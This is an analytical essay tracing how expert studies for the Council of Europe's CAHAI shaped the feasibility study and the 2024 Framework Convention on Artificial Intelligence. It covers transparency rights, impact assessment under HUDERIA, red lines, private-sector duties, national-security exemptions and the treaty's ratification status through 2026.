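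Mantelero acknowledges that some answers were much more detailed than others and that the categories overlap. "Equality", for example, has a separate entry with 8 mentions, although it is close to non-discrimination. The totals must also reflect what the departments work on, since an organisation with several bodies concerned with discrimination will probably mention it often. Still, the ranking differs noticeably from that in the ethics guidelines, where transparency came first and responsibility, which includes accountability, appeared in two-thirds of the documents. Mantelero used the survey as a starting list and based his case for regulation on the analysis of the four fields.

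### Transparency, from principle to draft provision

Transparency shows how the method works. In data protection, the starting point is Convention 108+, which gives people a right to learn the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them. Mantelero turns this into a right to know, on request, the reasoning behind an "AI-based decision process" whose results affect the person. The change matters because an AI system can affect someone without processing that person's data.

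Mantelero then adds a right to be told when one is interacting directly with an AI system, and to be given understandable information about its purpose and effects. People should be able to use this information to challenge an outcome. States would promote research on explainable AI. This is much more concrete than listing "transparency" as a principle, though he does not specify how detailed an explanation must be or what happens when nobody can explain a system's output.

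The meaning shifts in the other fields:

- In health, patients have a right to information about their treatment, but also a right not to know, unless their ignorance would seriously endanger others.
- In democracy, transparency protects the public as a whole. Citizens who use an online platform to discuss a bill should be able to find out how its software selects the contributions they see.
- In justice, judges should disclose which decisions depend on AI and how they used its results. For crime prevention, however, Mantelero would accept audits by independent authorities in place of full disclosure, so as not to weaken the deterrent effect.

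The transparency provision is one of 17 that Mantelero drafted for data protection. Although his subject was binding law, 14 of the 17 cite the Council of Europe's non-binding 2019 guidelines on AI and data protection, for which he had written a preliminary study. Only three cite Convention 108+, a treaty that had not yet entered into force. If states adopted these provisions in a treaty, they would be turning recent guidance into legal duties, which goes well beyond restating their existing obligations.

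### Health, democracy and justice

For health, Mantelero relied mainly on the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on human rights and biomedicine. He thought its specific safeguards, such as those on genetic treatment, needed no change. He wanted AI regulation to draw on its general ideas, including professional standards, committees of experts and public debate. He also pointed to the EU's rules on medical devices, which require stricter checks as the risk rises. He thought a similar scale could work for AI, although the variety of AI products would make them harder to classify.

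No comparable treaty covers democracy and justice, and Mantelero offers general principles and few draft provisions for them. Before a public body adopts an AI system, he wants people to ask whether the problem requires AI at all, which is close to Muller's Question Zero. He also wants contracts between governments and AI suppliers to be transparent. On elections, he finds no specific provisions in binding or non-binding texts on new forms of online disinformation. He proposes extending the existing rule against government interference in election coverage to AI systems that spread false information, and requiring equal conditions for all parties in AI-driven political advertising.

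For the courts, Mantelero adopts a distinction between "codified justice", the routine application of standard procedures to facts, and "equitable justice", which requires judgment about values in context. He would limit AI decisions to codified justice and keep them under human oversight. One of his reasons is that machine learning finds patterns in legal data but cannot perform legal reasoning. That reason is out of date, since current general-purpose models can construct and criticise legal arguments. His other reasons remain more persuasive. A government that chooses the courts' software could indirectly influence judges, and a judge who is free to reject a machine's answer may still accept it because that is easier.

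Mantelero is also more precise than Muller about predictive policing. Software that predicts where crime will occur may stigmatise neighbourhoods and the groups who live there, whereas software that predicts who will commit a crime also threatens the presumption of innocence. He thinks the evidence of benefits does not adequately justify the risks of predictions about individuals. He asks lawmakers to consider the issue carefully but does not propose a ban.

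### A binding instrument with sector rules

Mantelero compared the four fields and found few principles common to all of them: the primacy of the human being, individual self-determination, non-discrimination and human oversight. Some principles belong to only one field, like the independence of judges. Others, like transparency, have the same name across fields but require different rules in each. He concluded that only partial harmonisation was achievable.

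He therefore recommends that states adopt a binding instrument with general provisions for all fields and more specific ones where a field needs them. Non-binding instruments for individual sectors would supply the detailed rules. He calls this approach "co-regulatory" and argues that it would combine a clear legal framework with enough flexibility to keep up with the technology. His model is biomedicine, where additional protocols and recommendations supplement the Oviedo Convention.

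The design is sensible, and Mantelero's comparison of the fields supports it. His work gives weaker support for choosing a treaty, because he set out to find principles for "the future regulation of AI" and did not compare a new convention with alternatives such as amending existing treaties or enforcing them better. According to the Council of Europe, participants at the July plenary raised one of these alternatives when they suggested strengthening existing frameworks through additional protocols. Mantelero also describes his work as an initial study of four fields and says gaps remain, mainly in democracy and justice.

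### Are human rights the only universal reference?

Mantelero's approach depends on the stated assumption that "only the human rights framework can provide a universal reference for AI regulation". He does not argue for the assumption at length. In his view, ethics varies more with context and has too many competing theories.

Global Partners Digital's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (2020) supports part of this. The organisation argues that human rights have a recognition and status in international law that a new ethical framework would be unlikely to match. Human rights also assign responsibilities to both governments and companies. But the organisation concedes that countries interpret and implement human rights differently. Two states could therefore accept the same right to privacy and disagree about facial recognition, much as companies and regulators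 disagree about transparency.

Mantelero's sources pose another difficulty. His most detailed provisions come from data protection and health, where he relied largely on European texts. Going by figures in the Council of Europe's feasibility study, only eight non-member countries had joined the original Convention 108 by November 2020. For democracy and justice, he could draw on United Nations instruments with a far wider reach, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but he took mostly general principles from them.

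Ienca and Vayena's review found that privacy and fairness were the themes that varied least between regions, which weakens the claim that human rights are the "only" basis. But the guidelines disagree too much on practice for ethics to be an alternative. It would be easier to defend the claim that human rights are the best available legal basis, since many states have already accepted them as binding, and this would still support Mantelero's recommendation.

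### Israel, Japan and Mexico

The three national chapters cover observer states, none of which is a party to the ECHR. Japan and Mexico are observers to the Council of Europe as a whole, and Israel had become an observer to CAHAI by the July plenary.

The Israeli chapter draws largely on a report that the country's National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems had recently submitted to the government. Ben-Israel and colleagues present six ethical principles, a tool for assessing ethical risks and a case for "balanced regulation to foster innovation". The discussion of regulation takes up about four pages, compared with one for the principles. An annex maps how often ethical challenges arise at different stages of developing an AI system, which could help developers decide when to check for them.

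The chapter on Japan compares the roles of different actors in AI governance there and abroad. It deals mainly with discussions up to 2018 and says its details are expected to change, so it was already partly historical when it appeared. Akiko Ejima, a law professor at Meiji University, gave a more recent Japanese view at the July plenary. According to the Council of Europe, she recommended a bottom-up approach and the coexistence of different legal frameworks. Mantelero had called his own approach "top-down", and a single binding instrument would leave less room for the variety Ejima wanted.

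Jorge Cerdio's chapter on Mexico describes AI applications already in use and the law around them, with enough context to compare Mexico with other countries. About ten pages cover applications that serve a public interest and roughly one covers private ones, so the chapter is mostly useful as a record of public-interest uses. It has much less on the companies that worried Ienca and Vayena.

### The questionnaire for member states

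CAHAI mapped its member states' policies separately, through an online questionnaire, CAHAI(2020)09. It opened the consultation on 6 December 2019 and collected answers in two rounds, which closed on 28 February and 30 September 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Progress Report* (2020). Observers and other participants could also answer. The secretariat added questions about the use of AI against COVID-19 for the second round.

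According to the Council of Europe's summary in the feasibility study, thirty member states and four observer states had AI strategies or policies to build trust, support research and help businesses. Some of these came with ambitious funding programmes. Only four member states had adopted legal frameworks for particular AI systems, chiefly for testing and using autonomous cars, and two more were preparing rules on recruitment and on automated decisions by public authorities. Ethics charters and other soft law were more common, and one member state had started a voluntary certification programme.

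Only seven national strategies stressed the need to develop AI in line with ethical requirements and international human rights standards. The summary does not give the number of states that replied, so some states with no law in the results may simply not have answered. Even so, a treaty would have had few national AI laws to reconcile, and governments that had planned mainly for research and growth would have had to take on duties that most of their strategies did not mention.

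## Which of the proposals reached the feasibility study and the 2024 treaty?

The proposal for a treaty survived best, although several governments had doubts about binding rules when CAHAI first discussed the expert studies. Most of the other proposals appeared in the feasibility study in some form but were considerably weaker by the time states signed the treaty.

### The July 2020 debate over binding rules

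At the July 2020 plenary, Japan's representative asked CAHAI to avoid binding rules. According to the Council of Europe, Japan feared that such rules could create a hostile market environment and cause countries to fall behind global progress in AI. The United States wanted human rights to remain at the centre of innovation but warned against stifling it. Neither country had a vote in CAHAI, but their views probably mattered because a convention open to countries outside Europe would be worth less if the United States stayed out.

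Belgium's representative took the opposite view. She said there was growing evidence that a binding framework could add value, since existing instruments covered only specific aspects of AI. It could contain general principles, rules for particular sectors, mandatory measures such as human rights impact assessments, and checks by a national authority on systems already in use, she said. Russia also spoke of a convention, which would deal with the behaviour of those who design and use AI. Companies could supplement it with codes of practice.

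Germany wanted any framework to cover all applications of AI, and later in the meeting asked for a risk-based approach. These requests are compatible if the framework covers every system but the duties depend on the risk. Muller agreed that regulation should not stifle innovation, but argued that it should stifle "irresponsible innovation". Japan and Belgium could both have accepted that answer, but they would still have disagreed about which innovation was irresponsible and whether a treaty was needed to stop it.

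The dispute continued in the working group that drafted the feasibility study. Some members did not want the text to favour any legal form at the outset. CAHAI adopted the study unanimously in December.

In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI called for a "legal response" to fill gaps in existing law (paragraph 3), but it recommended a risk-based approach, partly to avoid stifling socially beneficial innovation (42). It wanted no additional rules for applications that posed no risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law (43). CAHAI also acknowledged that the European Court of Human Rights had no case law on AI and that it knew of no relevant cases pending there (63). Its argument for new law therefore relied on analysis of where existing instruments might fall short, without any Strasbourg judgment showing that the European Convention on Human Rights was inadequate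 for AI. This weakens the argument, though the technology was fairly new and cases reach Strasbourg only after national courts have dealt with them.

### The framework convention

Muller proposed a framework convention, and Mantelero proposed a binding instrument supplemented by non-binding rules for individual sectors. In the feasibility study, CAHAI favoured an approach close to Mantelero's. It expected a suitable framework to combine binding and non-binding instruments, and thought the binding part could be a convention or a framework convention, with general principles and some more detailed provisions.

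States adopted the proposal. After CAHAI's mandate ended in 2021, its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, as the digital policy organisation CAIDP reported in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). It opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The treaty leaves governments to decide much of the detail of each of the other four proposals.

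### Impact assessment and HUDERIA

Few participants in July 2020 objected to impact assessment itself, but they disagreed about which systems needed it and who should carry it out. The Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, wanted assessments for all applications, arguing that people can identify a high-risk system only after examining its effects on human rights. Jana Novohradska, CAHAI's gender equality rapporteur, considered self-assessment insufficient for high-risk applications. Access Now went further and said self-assessment could not be a way to ensure compliance with fundamental rights.

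The INGOs' argument is sound, but fully assessing every spam filter would cost a lot for little benefit. Briefly screening all systems and then fully assessing some would largely solve the problem. CAHAI was less specific in the opening chapters of the feasibility study, where it wrote that risks should be assessed "on a systematic and regular basis" (42) and that the assessment has to be repeated because the same technology can have different effects in different settings (44).

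CAHAI's working group had a draft method by March 2021. The eventual result was HUDERIA, a methodology for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted in November 2024. It has four parts:

1. an analysis of the system's context and risks;
2. consultation with the people it may affect;
3. an assessment of how likely and how severe the harm would be;
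4. a plan to reduce the harm and provide remedies.

In the first part, the people planning a system also consider whether AI is an appropriate solution to their problem. This question is close to Muller's Question Zero, except that the people answering it may already want to use the system.

HUDERIA is guidance, and states can use another method. Article 16 of the treaty is binding and requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These measures must include documentation, monitoring and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. The duty falls on the state, so national law determines whether a developer has to assess a particular product. This is weaker than the mandatory measures Belgium had described. It weakens Muller's own proposal less, because she had left open whether developers should have a legal duty.

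### Red lines

In paragraph 43 of the feasibility study, CAHAI wrote that states should consider a ban or moratorium, "where essential", on applications with significant or unknown risks that existing law could not adequately reduce. Its examples were remote biometric recognition and other tracking that could lead to mass surveillance or social scoring, and the covert manipulation of individuals. Most of Muller's list appears here in some form. Her unexplained item on "human-AI interfaces" is missing, and CAHAI discussed deep fakes elsewhere, as a threat to public debate. In a footnote, CAHAI added that a moratorium could end once certification or continuous monitoring provided appropriate guarantees.

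CAHAI also gave a practical reason for agreeing on red lines internationally. A government that bans a technology alone may worry that its companies will lose business to competitors abroad, and a common ban would remove that worry.

Article 16(4) of the treaty requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The article names no such use, so the treaty contains no common ban. A government that considers every current use compatible has nothing to prohibit, and any government could have introduced a ban without the treaty. Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty* accurately refers to the "possibility" of bans and moratoria. The proposal for bans was weakened more than any other that reached the treaty, because the countries that sign gain no assurance that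 others will respect the same limits.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, went much further. Article 5 prohibits social scoring and harmful manipulation, along with some practices not on Muller's list, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, including searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes. Deep fakes remain lawful but must generally be disclosed. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

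### New rights

In the feasibility study, CAHAI took up several of the new rights Muller had proposed. It proposed that people should have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, to receive a meaningful explanation of decisions that significantly affect them, and to have a person review such decisions. It also wanted to protect psychological and moral integrity against profiling and emotion recognition. Earlier in the study, it noted that a new instrument could go beyond Convention 108 by covering non-personal data and harm to society as a whole (47). Muller had wanted to cover non-personal data through her rights to explanation and data privacy.

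The treaty does not include the proposed new human rights, and its drafters did not intend to create any, according to the explanatory report. In place of Muller's right to autonomy, the treaty has a general principle of human dignity and individual autonomy (Article 7) and one of transparency and oversight (Article 8). Some of the practical content of the proposed rights became duties on states. Under Article 14, people affected by a system that could significantly affect human rights should be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest a decision. Article 15 provides for telling people, as appropriate, that they are interacting with AI.

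These duties could matter more than a broadly worded right to autonomy to someone wrongly refused a benefit by an AI system. But that person could not complain to the European Court of Human Rights about a breach of the treaty, because the Court enforces only the ECHR. They would have to bring the claim under national law or rely on an ECHR right, such as the right to respect for private life.

### Private companies and national security

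Access Now had asked CAHAI not to limit its work to the public sector, and Muller had wanted to put companies under a legal duty. In the feasibility study, CAHAI warned about the power of a few private platforms and about partnerships in policing and border control that blur the responsibilities of states and companies (36).

Article 3 of the treaty covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. A state must also address the risks from all other private activity in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it intends to do when it signs or ratifies.

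Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record of the treaty's status, lists three such declarations as of October 2026. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. The EU will apply the obligations by implementing the AI Act, and said other EU law may contribute. Companies in the EU will therefore mostly have duties that EU law already gives them. The proposal for duties on companies reached the treaty, but in a form that depends on each party's choice.

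Article 3 also lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human rights law. Muller would also have allowed national security exceptions to her red lines, but only in a controlled environment, a condition the treaty lacks. National defence is entirely outside the treaty's scope.

Muller's example of facial recognition in a public square shows the effect. If the police operate the cameras for ordinary crime, the treaty applies. If a security service operates the same cameras to look for foreign agents, the state need not apply it. If the cameras belong to a shopping centre, the rules depend on what the government has declared. A person crossing the square may be unable to tell which of these situations they are in. The ECHR still binds the state in all three.

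### How much came from the expert studies?

CAHAI cited all three studies in the feasibility study. Mantelero's influence is the clearest. In July CAHAI had only taken note of his analysis, but in December it wrote that it "supports the conclusions" that existing instruments do not always provide adequate safeguards (72). It used Ienca and Vayena's review for the narrower point that ethics guidelines disagree about practice (74).

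CAHAI cited Muller at the start of its discussion of AI's impact and again on the balance of power between those who track people and the people they track. It also seems to have used her text without citing her. The passage on red lines permits exceptional use only in "controlled environments" and, if applicable, for limited periods, almost exactly as Muller had written. Her phrase "group anonymity" appears in the discussion of demonstrations (26). CAHAI also repeated her concern about people who share an address, income level or debts with others, but applied it to software that predicts reoffending (23). These similarities are too specific to be coincidental and show that the drafters worked from her study, but they don't show that it changed anyone's mind.

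Several of the broader ideas had other sources. CAHAI cited the European Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI for the risk-based approach, and the EU expert group for its work on defining AI. For international agreement on red lines, it cited a paper by Pekka Ala-Pietilä and Nathalie Smuha, who had respectively chaired and coordinated that group. Muller had also belonged to the group, which may explain some of the resemblance between her study and CAHAI's. Convention 108+ already provided for impact assessments in data protection, and the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights had recommended them for AI in 2019. A September 2020 report for the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly had also proposed a binding instrument on AI, possibly a convention. Given these sources, CAHAI could well have recommended impact assessment and considered a treaty without the expert studies.

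### Signatures, ratification and criticism

The treaty was not in force in late October 2026. It had 21 signatories, most recently Albania on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe. The signatories were the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states and five other countries: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country had signed separately. All Council of Europe members outside the EU had signed except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey.

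Only the EU has ratified the treaty. The European Parliament had first consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as consent to the EU's signature, but the EU had signed in 2024, so the vote must have been about ratification. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, the Council of Europe announced. The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states, Mobile World Live reported. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. Switzerland is one candidate, and a conference in Zurich in September discussed its path to ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention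 Marks Two Years* (2026).

Critics doubt the treaty will achieve much even then. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who took part in the drafting for civil society, told Reuters in September 2024 that its provisions were too broad and had too many caveats to be reliably enforceable. She also objected to the national security exemption and the lighter treatment of private companies. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's secretary general, emphasised the treaty's "potentially global reach", and the British minister Peter Kyle said it would strengthen the United Kingdom's domestic approach.

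These replies do not answer Fanucci's point about enforcement. A better defence is that looser obligations allowed more countries to join. Japan and the United States both worried about regulation in 2020 but later signed the treaty, which gives this defence some support. However, signing has not yet bound either country to the treaty's obligations, and by October 2026 neither had declared how it would deal with private companies.
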